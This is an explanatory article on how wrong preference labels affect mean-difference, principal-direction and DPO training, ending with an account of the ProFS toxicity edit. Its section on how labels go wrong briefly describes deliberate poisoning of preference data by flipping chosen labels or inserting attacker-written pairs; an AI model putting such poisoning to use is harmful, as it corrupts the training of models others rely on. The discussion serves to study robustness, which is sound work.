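# How averages, principal directions and DPO withstand corrupted preference labels

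## Preference pairs, wrong labels and two ways to learn from them

A large language model gets most of its abilities by learning to predict text. Developers then tune it on judgements about its answers to make it more helpful and less likely to do harm. These judgements usually come as preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt (the user's request), two answers to it, and a label that marks the better one. Paid annotators, volunteers or other language models supply the labels, and they get some wrong. Somebody may also tamper with labels on purpose.

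The damage from wrong labels depends on how the labels went wrong and how the training method uses the pairs. Some methods reduce all the pairs to a summary, such as an average or a single direction in feature space. Others, most notably direct preference optimization (DPO), train on each pair separately, so every pair directly affects the model.

In one preference pair from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations released by the AI company Anthropic, a user looking for date ideas says board games are a great idea and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" One answer is written as if by an expert on board games and offers to design a new one. The other lists dancing, the beach, a long walk, and cooking together. The original annotator preferred the first. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, count this as a clear mistake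 because the first answer recommends nothing, whether the user wanted more games or more activities. Swapping the winner and loser corrects the pair without changing either text. A label flip is the same swap applied to a correct pair.

### From a label to a gradient

To learn from such labels one needs a rule that connects them with quality. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank chess players. Each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and the chance that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between their scores:

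P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

With a gap of 0, the two answers are equally likely to win. The better answer wins 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and 95% of the time with a gap of 3. So the worse answer sometimes wins even when nobody has made a mistake, and it wins more often when the gap is small.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a model of r to the labels. It then trains the language model to earn high reward while staying close to a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π₀(y|x) for the same probability under the reference model, and β for the constant that sets how strongly training penalises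 distance from the reference. For any reward r, the model that strikes the best balance is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, and it cancels as soon as one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's. With w for the winning answer and l for the losing one, what remains is the margin:

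z = β [ log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) ].

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of the observed label is σ(z), so the DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(z). The two models are identical at the start of training, so z is 0. With β = 0.1, if training raises the winner's log-probability by 10 and lowers the loser's by 20, z becomes 3.

The gradient takes two lines. Since the derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), the derivative of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), which equals −σ(−z). The chain rule does the rest:

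gradient of the loss = −β · σ(−z) · [ ∇ log π(w|x) − ∇ log π(l|x) ].

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The factor σ(−z) scales the pair's update. It is 0.5 at z = 0, where each pair starts before training, 0.05 at z = 3, and 0.95 at z = −3. Pairs that the model still ranks against their labels therefore get the most weight.

This weight makes sense when the labels are clean, and Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without it, so one cannot simply drop it. But it also amplifies wrong labels. Suppose the model has learned a preference well enough to reach z = 3, and the same pair appears again with its label flipped. The margin is now −3, so the flipped copy gets about twenty times the weight of the correct one. The loss has no way to distinguish a mislabelled pair from a difficult one.

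### Three vectors

The summary methods start from features: each answer becomes a list of numbers, often the internal activations of a language model. The difference vector v of a pair is the winner's features minus the loser's, and a flip turns v into −v. Take three pairs and two features, and suppose that the first feature measures how well an answer addresses the question and the second how long it is. Let the difference vectors be

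(1, 2), (1, −2) and (1, 0).

Each winner is one unit more to the point than its loser. One winner is also much longer than its loser, one is much shorter, and one is the same length.

The mean difference is the average of these vectors, (1, 0), which equals the winners' average minus the losers' average. The differences in length cancel, leaving only the difference in relevance.

The principal direction is the unit vector u that gives the difference vectors v the largest sum of squared projections (u·v)². It is usually found by singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, but this example is simple enough to work out by hand. The squares of the first coordinates add up to 3, those of the second to 8, and the cross products 2, −2 and 0 cancel, so the principal direction is (0, 1), which corresponds to length. It is at right angles to the mean of the same three pairs, so neither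 can be assumed to substitute for the other. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its difference vector, which changes the mean but not the squared projections, so the principal direction stays the same whichever of the three labels flip, provided the mean is not subtracted first.

DPO is closely related to these summaries. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses a log-linear policy, a simplified model in which the score of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features, with weights θ that start at θ₀. The normalising terms cancel again, the margin becomes z = β (θ − θ₀)·v, and the gradient for one pair is −β σ(−z) v. At the start, the factor σ(−z) is one half for every pair, so DPO's first full-batch gradient step goes exactly along the mean difference. After that, the factor varies between pairs and the two methods diverge.

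### How labels go wrong

In the simplest model of corruption, the random flip, every pair has the same probability ε of having its winner and loser swapped, regardless of the texts. Chowdhury and colleagues assume ε is below one half. Inattention comes closest to this in practice. A worker who answers a fifth of the pairs without reading them will flip about a tenth of the labels, since half of the guesses will be right. Language models used as judges have a comparable weakness, because the order of the answers can change their verdict. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, showed three of them the same pairs in both orders and saw the verdict reverse on 24% to 45% of items. If a dataset shuffles the order of its answers, this bias affects pairs more or less at random.

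Experimenters like random flips because they are easy to make. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a study of label correction, describes a typical procedure that swaps each training pair independently with a probability of 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30% and gives every method the same corrupted copy.

Real mistakes depend on what the annotator is reading, so Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip probability. They estimate it from the length of the answers, the size of the margin, and how improbable the texts are under a language model, which is a rough gauge of how hard they are to read. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, define a related kind of uncertain data, where the right label appears with probability σ(gap/ω) and a larger ω means vaguer judgement. Setting ω = 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, in which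 annotators prefer the worse answer 12% of the time when the reward gap is 2 and 38% of the time when it is 0.5.

Other content-dependent flips systematically favour one kind of answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists verbosity bias (longer answers look more helpful) and confidence bias (a fluent wrong answer beats a hesitant correct one) among the common errors, along with annotators whose standards drift over time. Random flips on average only shorten a mean difference, whereas flips that favour long answers tilt it towards length, and more data with the same bias will not correct this.

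In chosen flips, an adversary picks which pairs to flip, up to a budget of K. The adversary needs an annotator's account or write access to the file. All the texts remain genuine, so a reader who skims the dataset sees nothing odd. Xu and colleagues mention distraction and malicious alteration of annotations among the sources of noise.

When data is replaced, the texts change too, or new pairs are added. This is not always hostile. HH-Golden, one of the training sets in *PLC-DPO*, keeps the prompts of HH-RLHF and replaces the preferred answers with better ones. But anyone who can do that can also insert a prompt and an answer they wrote themselves, and so largely design the difference vector. Public datasets that accept contributions from strangers are vulnerable to this.

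### How often it happens

Jha's August 2026 audit used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. On the 2,885 items where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The rate was 8.5% on 246 items from the benchmark MT-Bench, where the audit compared the benchmark's authors with recruited experts. Items where each group agreed internally were presumably easier than the rest. Across all of MultiPref, the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, though they used a five-point scale, so some of these disagreements may be only of degree.

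When Jha sorted the items by the difference in overall quality between the two competing models, the groups disagreed about equally often in every bracket, between 48% and 51% of the time. This fits poorly with the idea that flips are concentrated in close calls, but it doesn't refute it. A strong model can give a weak answer, so two answers may be close in quality even when the models differ widely. The result does suggest that a model's overall quality is a poor guide to which labels to distrust.

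Agreement is somewhat better when experts judge long documents. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts label each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. They agreed more on law than on the arts.

The rate at which experts disagree differs from the flip rate, which is the share of labels that are wrong. If every pair had a right answer and each expert missed it independently with probability e, two experts would disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 28.6% would then mean that e is about 17%. But experts could also disagree this often without making any errors, because their tastes differ. The agreement rate alone is not enough to distinguish errors from differences in taste.

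Re-reading pairs can reveal wrong labels, up to a point. Yeh and colleagues had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 pairs from HH-RLHF. The majority preferred the answer that the original annotator had rejected for 25% of the pairs, and found both answers bad for another 25%. With 160 pairs, sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way. Among the pairs on which the three relabellers disagreed, only 2% of the disagreements were plain mislabelling. The rest came mostly from different thresholds for the same fault (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions of taste (28%). In one example, a visitor to San Diego wants more suggestions, and one answer offers Legoland and the zoo while the other offers shops and craft beer, so it would be odd to call either label an error.

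Automatic audits produce larger and less trustworthy numbers. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels a trained classifier finds implausible, on five datasets. It flagged 48% of SHP, 39% of HH-RLHF, 6% of UltraFeedback, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. Nobody re-read the flagged items. A rate near half may well mean that the classifier could not predict the labels, rather than that they were wrong. The 39% for HH-RLHF is also well above the 25% that human readers reversed.

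Annotators can also disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once on a hundred-point scale. One person rated an exchange of "Hello" and a stock greeting at 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 29% of the ratings on prompts that differed only in wording were more than 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such responses express no preference and others express one the annotator formed on the spot, so there is no true label for a flip to reverse. They also found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so this noise does not cancel in a mean. However, these are ratings of single items, not labels on pairs, and the study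 has no independent measure of harm to show which half was right.

Measuring the true error rate of preference labels requires knowing the right answers. In simulated control tasks, a formula defines the reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human labels with this formula for two datasets in which a robot hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the formula 60% and 55% of the time. Random labels would contradict it only about 50% of the time, so carelessness cannot be the whole explanation. Most likely, the labelers were judging something that the formula leaves out.

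Experiments with injected flips treat the original labels as correct. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but the stated flip rate then covers only the flips the experimenter added. If 25% of the labels were already wrong, flipping 30% at random leaves 40% wrong, not 55%, because some of the flips correct existing errors.

### What one bad pair can do

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that survive bad data, offers two measures of damage. The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far from where it should be. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) puts it at 1/(N + 1) for an average, because one bad observation added to N good ones can move the average any distance. The median's breakdown point is one half. Influence is the effect of a single data point on the estimate as a function of where that point lies. For the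 average it has no upper limit, as *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) notes, because a point's effect grows in proportion to its distance from the average.

The textbook result assumes that the bad point can be anything, but a flip can only change the sign of a vector already in the data, which limits how far it can move the mean. In the example above, replacing (1, 0) with (−1000, 0) moves the mean from (1, 0) to about (−333, 0). Flipping (1, 0) instead moves the mean to (1/3, 0), which is shorter but points the same way. In general, flipping one of n pairs, with difference vector v, subtracts 2v/n from the mean, and K flips move it by at most 2K/n times the length of the longest difference vector. However many labels flip, the mean never becomes longer than that vector.

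So flips alone never make the mean difference break down in the classical sense. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* points out that the definition needs adapting when the quantity of interest is bounded. For a direction, the natural measure is the number of flips needed to make it point the wrong way. In the example, flipping any two of the three pairs is enough. A single flip can also do harm, depending on the pair. Flipping (1, 2) gives a mean of (1/3, −4/3), which is 76 degrees away from the clean mean.

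The same reasoning applies to DPO in the log-linear model. Each pair's gradient has length β σ(−z)|v|, and since σ(−z) is always below 1, a flipped pair's gradient can never exceed β|v|. It can approach that bound while the gradients of the clean pairs shrink. An attacker who replaces data can raise the bound by supplying a longer v, though perhaps not without limit. Im and Li measured the final-layer features of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, after the model's own normalisation step, and found that their lengths were nearly the same for every text, with a spread of less than 1%. With features like these, a difference vector can be at most about twice that length, whatever text an attacker writes.

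A flipped vector keeps its original length, which makes the flip both mild and hard to find. A defence can spot a vector of length 1000 among vectors of length 2 and discard it or cap its length, but checking lengths won't reveal a flip.

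## An average and a logistic fit under random flips

Random flips shorten a mean difference by a known factor but do not change its expected direction, so it hardly needs a defence against them. A logistic fit to the same pairs, which is equivalent to DPO for a log-linear policy, lacks this protection. On some datasets, a flip rate of a few per cent makes the fit rank half the pairs wrongly.

### Why the mean keeps its direction

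Let v be the difference vector of a correctly labelled pair, and μ the mean of v over all pairs. Random flips multiply v by a sign s, which is −1 with probability ε and +1 with probability 1 − ε. The average of s is therefore 1 − 2ε. Since s is independent of v, the average of their product is the product of their averages:

E[s v] = E[s] · E[v] = (1 − 2ε) μ.

At a flip rate of 10% the expected mean is 0.8μ, and at 40% it is 0.2μ. It is zero at 50% and reverses direction beyond that. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) reach the same result in *An Average Classification Algorithm* by treating the corrupted data as a mixture in which a share 1 − ε has mean μ and a share ε has mean −μ, so the overall mean is (1 − 2ε)μ. When a mean difference is used to rank two answers, the ranking depends only on the sign of their feature difference projected onto it, so shortening the vector without reversing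 it leaves the rankings unchanged.

The proof holds only if the flips are independent of content. In the earlier example with vectors (1, 2), (1, −2) and (1, 0), the second coordinate is length. If annotators flip 30% of the labels on pairs like (1, −2), where the better answer is much shorter, and 10% of the other labels, the expected mean is (0.67, 0.27), which leans 22 degrees towards length.

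Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that the proof also fails when the flip rate differs between the two labels. In preference data, the labels would be "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better", and an annotator who favours whatever comes first makes more mistakes when the second answer is better. Shuffling the answers solves this problem.

### The price in pairs

A real dataset gives an average over n pairs, which misses the expected value by some random error. Flips shorten the signal without reducing this error. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean difference vectors, a short calculation (using s² = 1) gives the covariance of the flipped ones as

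Σ + 4ε(1 − ε) μμᵀ.

The extra term lies entirely along μ, so it makes the length of the estimate less certain but doesn't tilt it. The scatter at right angles to μ is unchanged, but it tilts the estimate more because flipping multiplies the mean vector's length by 1 − 2ε. Since the error of an average falls as 1/√n, estimating the direction with the same precision takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.25 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 2,500 times at 49%.

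Van Rooyen and colleagues give a guarantee that holds for any data whose feature vectors have length at most 1. With 10,000 pairs, the sample mean lies within 0.034 of its expected value at least 95% of the time. If the clean mean has length 0.2, its estimated direction is then off by at most about 10 degrees. At a flip rate of 40%, the mean shrinks to length 0.04, and the guarantee allows an error of up to 57 degrees. Actual errors are usually well below these worst-case bounds, but they grow in the same proportion.

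### A logistic fit that a few flips can ruin

The main negative result comes from research on boosting, a family of methods that combine many weak predictors into a weighted vote. AdaBoost, the best-known, often does badly on noisy data. The usual explanation was that its exponential loss puts too much weight on mislabelled examples, so researchers proposed boosters whose losses give them less weight, such as LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that switching to another convex loss doesn't solve the problem.

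Long and Servedio's theorem covers every convex potential, meaning a loss φ(z) that is convex, never increases with the margin z, has a continuous derivative that is negative at z = 0, and approaches zero as z grows. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)), which equals DPO's −log σ(z), meets these conditions. For any convex potential and any flip rate between 0 and 50%, they construct four examples in a plane, two of them identical, that some linear rule classifies correctly. But the linear rule that minimises the expected loss under random flips gets two of the four wrong, which is no better than guessing.

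The set depends on the loss and the flip rate, so the theorem doesn't imply that logistic fits usually fail. The mechanism is easier to see in a version with round numbers, where a quarter of the pairs have the difference vector (1, 0), another quarter have (0.01, 0.05), and the remaining half have (0.01, −0.01). All three vectors have a positive projection on the direction (1, 0), so that direction ranks every pair correctly. Random noise then flips 10% of the labels.

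The clean mean is (0.25 + 0.0025 + 0.005, 0.0125 − 0.005) = (0.2575, 0.0075). Multiplying by 0.8 gives a noisy mean of (0.206, 0.006). The logistic fit has weights θ and gives each pair a margin of z = θ·v, which corresponds to DPO with β = 1 and a reference model at θ₀ = 0. The expected loss is lowest where the vectors v, each multiplied by its share and by 0.9 − σ(z), add up to zero. This happens at θ ≈ (2.32, 18.78), where 0.9 − σ(z) is −0.011 for the first group, 0.176 for the second and 0.441 for the third.

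| Share of pairs | Difference vector | Margin in the logistic fit | Projection on the noisy mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | (1, 0) | 2.32 | 0.206 |
| 1/4 | (0.01, 0.05) | 0.96 | 0.0024 |
| 1/2 | (0.01, −0.01) | −0.16 | 0.0020 |

The noisy mean gets all three groups right. The logistic fit gets the third one wrong, and that is half of the data.

A tenth of the pairs with the long vector (1, 0) carry the wrong label. A large first weight would give those pairs a large loss, so the fit keeps that weight near 2.3. The two groups of short vectors then get a margin of only 0.023 from the first coordinate. Raising the second weight by one unit adds 0.05 to the margin of the second group and subtracts only 0.01 from that of the third. Although the third group is twice as large, this lowers the total loss, and it continues to do so after the third group's margin becomes negative. The resulting fit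 ranks half the pairs wrongly, yet its expected loss is 0.568, against 0.594 for the best multiple of the correct direction (1, 0). Long and Servedio call the second group the "puller" and the third the "penalizers".

The third group changes sign once the flip rate passes about 1.2%, far below 10%. The vectors can also be less unequal in length. If 0.01 is replaced by any number γ up to about 0.057, so that the vectors are (1, 0), (γ, 5γ) and (γ, −γ), the third group is still wrong at a flip rate of 10%. Preference data could well contain such a mixture of long and short vectors. Im and Li found that the features of single texts have nearly equal lengths, but the difference between the features of two almost identical answers is still short.

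In ordinary classification, the fit could include an intercept, a constant added to every score. As van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) note in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, the example would then have a trivial solution, because all the labels are positive and a positive constant gets them all right. A fit to preference pairs can't include an intercept, because swapping the two answers has to reverse the verdict, so the construction applies to them unchanged.

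### The unhinged loss

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* is a reply to Long and Servedio. Van Rooyen and colleagues look for losses that rank all possible models in the same order with and without random flips, whatever the flip rate below 50%. They prove that a loss ℓ has this property exactly when ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is the same constant C for every z. One direction takes a line. A pair with margin z under its correct label has margin −z when flipped, so its expected loss is

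(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(z) + εC.

This is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, and neither changes which model comes out best. The logistic loss is far from meeting the constant-sum condition. Its values at z and −z add up to 1.4 when z = 0 and 3.1 when z = 3, and the sum keeps growing about as fast as z. Researchers have since designed preference-training losses based on the same condition.

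If the loss must also be convex, it has to be a straight line. The condition gives ℓ(z) = C − ℓ(−z), and the right-hand side is concave when ℓ is convex, so ℓ is both convex and concave. Up to scale and an added constant, the only such loss that is lower for correct labels is ℓ(z) = 1 − z. Van Rooyen and colleagues call it the unhinged loss because it is the hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − z), without the bend. It has no lower bound, so it is not a convex potential and Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't apply.

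The loss has no lower limit, so the weights would grow forever without a penalty. With a penalty of (λ/2)|θ|², setting the derivative of 1 − θ·μ + (λ/2)|θ|² to zero gives θ = μ/λ. This is the mean difference, and λ affects only its length. In classification, this solution is the centroid classifier, which averages the examples of each class and scores a new example by which average it resembles more. Averaging is therefore a form of loss minimisation that uses the only convex loss immune in the strong sense.

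Some other convex losses are immune in a weaker sense, which requires only that the flips leave the final accuracy unchanged. The square loss (1 − z)² is one of them for linear models. Non-convex losses are not necessarily immune in either sense. Van Rooyen and colleagues tested two that other researchers had proposed for noisy labels, using Long and Servedio's points with 30% of labels flipped, and models trained with either one got half of the examples wrong.

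They also ran the centroid classifier on samples of 800 noisy examples from a dataset of the same kind. It made no errors on clean test data up to a flip rate of 40%, while the logistic loss had an error rate of 22% to 25% at every flip rate from 10% to 40%. At 49% the centroid classifier also failed, with an error rate that averaged 34% and varied enormously between trials. By the rule for sample sizes, 800 examples at that flip rate are equivalent to about a third of one clean example.

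*An Average Classification Algorithm* gives a weaker guarantee, adapted from earlier work by Ghosh and colleagues, for flip rates that vary from pair to pair. If every pair's flip rate is at most ε_max, and ε_max is below one half, then training with a loss that meets the symmetry condition gives a clean loss at most 1/(1 − 2ε_max) times the lowest achievable. With a worst rate of 40%, the factor is 5. The bound is useful mainly when some model in the class has a clean loss close to zero.

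### DPO starts as an average

DPO begins training on the immune side of this divide. Let g be the gradient of the winner's log-probability minus the gradient of the loser's. Every pair starts with weight 1/2, so the first gradient over the whole dataset is

−(β/2) · (average of g over all pairs).

This holds for a full language model as well as for the log-linear policy. The vector g is a difference vector in the space of the model's parameters, and a flip turns it into −g, so random flips multiply the expected first gradient by 1 − 2ε and do not change its direction. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, derive a version of this average for a simplified model that predicts a single token, and present their own toxicity edit as a denoised version of that one step. In practice, the first step uses a batch of pairs instead of the whole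 dataset, so it has the larger sampling error of a small average. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's gradient, which changes the step's direction from that of the plain mean.

After the first step the weights change. Consider a pair whose margin under its correct label is z. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct and the pair contributes with weight σ(−z). Otherwise it contributes with weight σ(z) in the opposite direction. On average this leaves

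(1 − ε) σ(−z) − ε σ(z) = σ(−z) − ε.

At z = 0 the net weight is 1/2 − ε. It falls to zero at z = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for a flip rate of 10%, and is negative beyond that, so further training lowers the margin. Under the unhinged loss the net weight is 1 − 2ε at every margin. The two methods therefore diverge once some pairs have much larger margins than others.

In the example with three groups, a logistic fit that starts at θ = 0 and follows the expected gradient with a learning rate of 1 takes many steps to get the third group wrong. The first step is in the direction of the noisy mean. The margin of the long vectors passes 2 in fewer than 70 steps and then levels off, while the second weight grows by about 0.003 per step. The third group is ranked incorrectly only after the second weight overtakes the first, at roughly 850 steps, so stopping earlier gives a model that ranks all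 three groups correctly.

Long and Servedio show that early stopping does not protect boosting from random flips in general, but their proof relies on a booster that changes one weight at a time, moving it all the way to its best value. They rotate the dataset so that the bad solution lies on an axis, which lets the booster reach it in one step. Gradient descent on all the weights together starts along the mean difference under any rotation of the data, so this proof doesn't apply to DPO.

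Penalising the size of the weights acts much like stopping early. With small weights, every margin z stays near zero, where the logistic loss is close to the straight line log 2 − z/2, an unhinged loss at half scale. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, for every twice-differentiable convex potential, the direction of the penalised solution approaches that of the mean difference as the penalty strength λ grows. For the hinge loss, the two directions are identical when λ is at least the squared length of the longest feature vector. In the example, a penalty of (λ/2)|θ|² with λ of about 0.0012 is enough to correct the errors on the third group. The form of the penalty matters, however, as Long and Servedio construct a different dataset on which limiting the sum of the weights' absolute values leads to an error rate of nearly 50%.

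A short training run, a low learning rate or an explicit penalty on the weights keeps DPO near the mean difference. For a log-linear policy, raising DPO's constant β does not, even though β sets how strongly training penalises distance from the reference model. The loss depends on θ only through the product β(θ − θ₀), so doubling β halves the distance θ − θ₀ at the optimum but leaves its direction unchanged, and the policy still ranks the same pairs wrongly.

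Only experiments can show how far real DPO runs move from their starting direction. Following earlier work by Raina and colleagues, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) describe DPO's effect on a model's final activations in *MetaSteer* as roughly a shift along one fixed direction for all inputs. That would make a trained model resemble a summary method more than its loss suggests. But the description relies on a local linear approximation. For answers of many tokens, the identity behind the description holds exactly only where the two answers first diverge. Neither group tested the description with flipped labels.

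### When the average is the worse choice

Immunity means only that flips do no additional harm, so a mean that is immune to them can still rank pairs wrongly. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* includes a clean dataset where this happens. Written as difference vectors, it consists of (1, 2), (1, −4) and (1, −1) in equal shares. Their mean is (1, −1), whose dot product with the first vector is 1 − 2 = −1, so the mean ranks a third of the pairs wrongly at every flip rate, including zero. The direction (1, 0) ranks them all correctly.

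The logistic fit finds that direction. With a flip rate of ε = 10% its solution is θ = (2.2, 0), and at any other rate below 50% it is some other positive multiple of (1, 0). This is the reverse of Long and Servedio's example. The logistic loss is lowest when every pair has the margin log((1 − ε)/ε), because the model's confidence in each label then matches the actual chance that the label is correct. Here θ = (2.2, 0) gives all three pairs that margin. In the earlier dataset no choice of two weights could do so, and the fit had to accept a higher loss on some groups to lower it on others.

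A model flexible enough to give each pair its own margin avoids that trade-off. If annotators would prefer answer a with probability p without flips, random flips at rate ε change this to (1 − 2ε)p + ε, which stays on the same side of one half. At a flip rate of 10%, a preference of 95% becomes 86%, and the best margin falls from 2.9 to 1.8 but stays positive. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that any reasonable loss, including the logistic loss, is immune to random flips when the class of models contains every possible function. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, likewise attribute the negative result to linear models, not to the loss or the algorithm.

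This counts in DPO's favour, as a large language model is far more flexible than a plane with two weights. But the result applies to unlimited data, where every pair has in effect been labelled many times. If each pair is labelled only once, a flexible model can also lower its training loss by memorising the wrong labels. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe the choice of model as a trade-off, since more flexible models need larger samples.

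The average also ignores covariance, the way features vary together, so a feature that varies widely for reasons unrelated to quality can dominate it. The square loss corrects for this by multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the matrix E[vvᵀ]. A flip doesn't change vvᵀ, so the square-loss solution also keeps its direction under random flips. That direction can still be wrong. For the three groups of the worked example, it is (1.03, 11.0), which gets the third group wrong even on clean labels.

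Experiments on real classification data show both outcomes. Van Rooyen and colleagues compared the losses on several public datasets, flipping labels at random in 125 trials per setting. The table gives the average error in per cent for two of them: splice (DNA sequences) and a set of handwritten zeros and sevens.

| Flip rate | Splice: mean | Splice: logistic | Digits: mean | Digits: logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
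| 0% | 19 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 19 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20% | 19 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| 30% | 19 | 14 | 1 | 17 |
| 40% | 22 | 28 | 2 | 31 |
| 49% | 45 | 47 | 34 | 48 |

On the digits, the mean does at least as well as the logistic fit at every flip rate. On splice, the mean's error barely changes up to 30% flips, as the theory predicts, but it starts so high that the logistic fit remains better until somewhere between 30% and 40%. The square loss has an error of only 2% on clean splice data, which suggests that the mean does worse there because it ignores covariance. At 40% flips, the square loss's error reaches 28%, matching the logistic fit's, so its immunity in expectation helps little with a sample of that size.

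A flat error curve can also be misleading. On a third dataset, about housing, the mean's error stays at 5% up to a flip rate of 30%, while the logistic fit's error doubles from 5% to 10%. But only about 7% of the examples are positive, so a rule that always answers "negative" would do almost as well as the mean. On clean labels, the mean scored a randomly chosen positive example below a randomly chosen negative one 69% of the time, compared with 15% for the logistic fit. This ranking comparison is the relevant one for preference data, where ranking is the whole purpose.

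Even Long and Servedio's experiment does not favour the average. To test whether their result depended on real-valued features, they built datasets of 4,000 examples with 21 features, each either 1 or −1, again made up of large-margin examples, pullers and penalizers. Before the flips, a majority vote over the features gets every example right. With 10% of the labels flipped, the training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, a booster with a milder loss.

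For these datasets, the mean difference has an expected weight of 0.45 on each of the first eleven features and 0.10 on each of the last ten, before the factor 1 − 2ε. In every penalizer, the first eleven features sum to −1 and the last ten to 2 (in the direction of the correct label), so the score is −0.45 + 0.20 = −0.25. The mean therefore misclassifies every penalizer, with or without flips, and its error of 50% is well above that of any of the three boosters.

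In *The efficiency of logistic regression compared to normal discriminant analysis*, Bi and Jeske (2010) compared the two approaches in a more regular setting, with two normally distributed classes that have the same covariance matrix. Normal discriminant analysis multiplies the difference between the class means by the inverse of the covariance matrix and adds a cutoff. Bi and Jeske let the flip rate differ between the classes. At low flip rates, the error of both methods in large samples rose only slightly. Logistic regression deteriorated less than discriminant analysis, especially when the two classes lay close together.

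The cutoff may explain part of this disadvantage, which at first seems to contradict the mean's immunity to flips. Mixing some of each class into the other shortens the difference between the class means without changing its direction. It also adds spread to the covariance matrix, but only along that difference, and some algebra shows that the direction found by discriminant analysis stays the same in the limit of large samples. The cutoff does move when the flip rates are unequal, because it depends on the midpoint between the two means and on the apparent sizes of the classes. Preference pairs need no cutoff, so they would avoid that part of the disadvantage, but not any part that comes from sampling error.

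## Removing a principal direction to reduce toxicity

Randomly flipping preference labels shortens a mean difference, but no flip changes the squared projections that define a principal direction. Uppaal and colleagues rely on this property in ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which finds the directions in which toxic and non-toxic texts differ most and removes them from a model's weights. In their test with flipped labels, ProFS hardly changed, while DPO steadily got worse. ProFS is immune to flips because it makes almost no use of the labels, so it works only if the strongest difference between the paired texts is the unwanted one.

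The study came out in 2024 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Its models are now small and old. The main one, GPT-2 medium, is from 2019 and has 355 million parameters. The largest have about 7 billion.

### How the edit works

The preference pairs come from earlier work by Lee and colleagues. Each pair has a non-toxic text and a counterpart with the same opening. A text generator steered towards toxicity wrote the counterpart. In one pair, both texts start with "NY 92 begins as a". One continues with a short film and a series of interviews, the other with a dumpster fire. The generator sometimes failed to produce toxic text. For example, neither text is toxic in a pair about netball associations.

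At each layer the language model turns a text into a vector. For every layer in the upper part of the model, ProFS then takes four steps:

1. Subtract the non-toxic text's vector from the toxic text's vector in each pair and stack the results as the rows of a matrix T₀. These are difference vectors with the sign reversed, which makes no difference here.
2. Average the vectors of the non-toxic texts to get the corpus mean μ, and remove the part of every row that lies along it: T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/|μ|²).
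3. Apply singular value decomposition to T, keep the k directions u₁, …, u_k with the most energy, and form the projection P = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_ku_kᵀ.
4. Replace the output weights W of the layer's MLP, the block that processes each token's vector separately, with (I − P)W.

After the last step, the MLP can no longer write anything along the removed directions. The edit needs no training, and the new weights replace the old ones.

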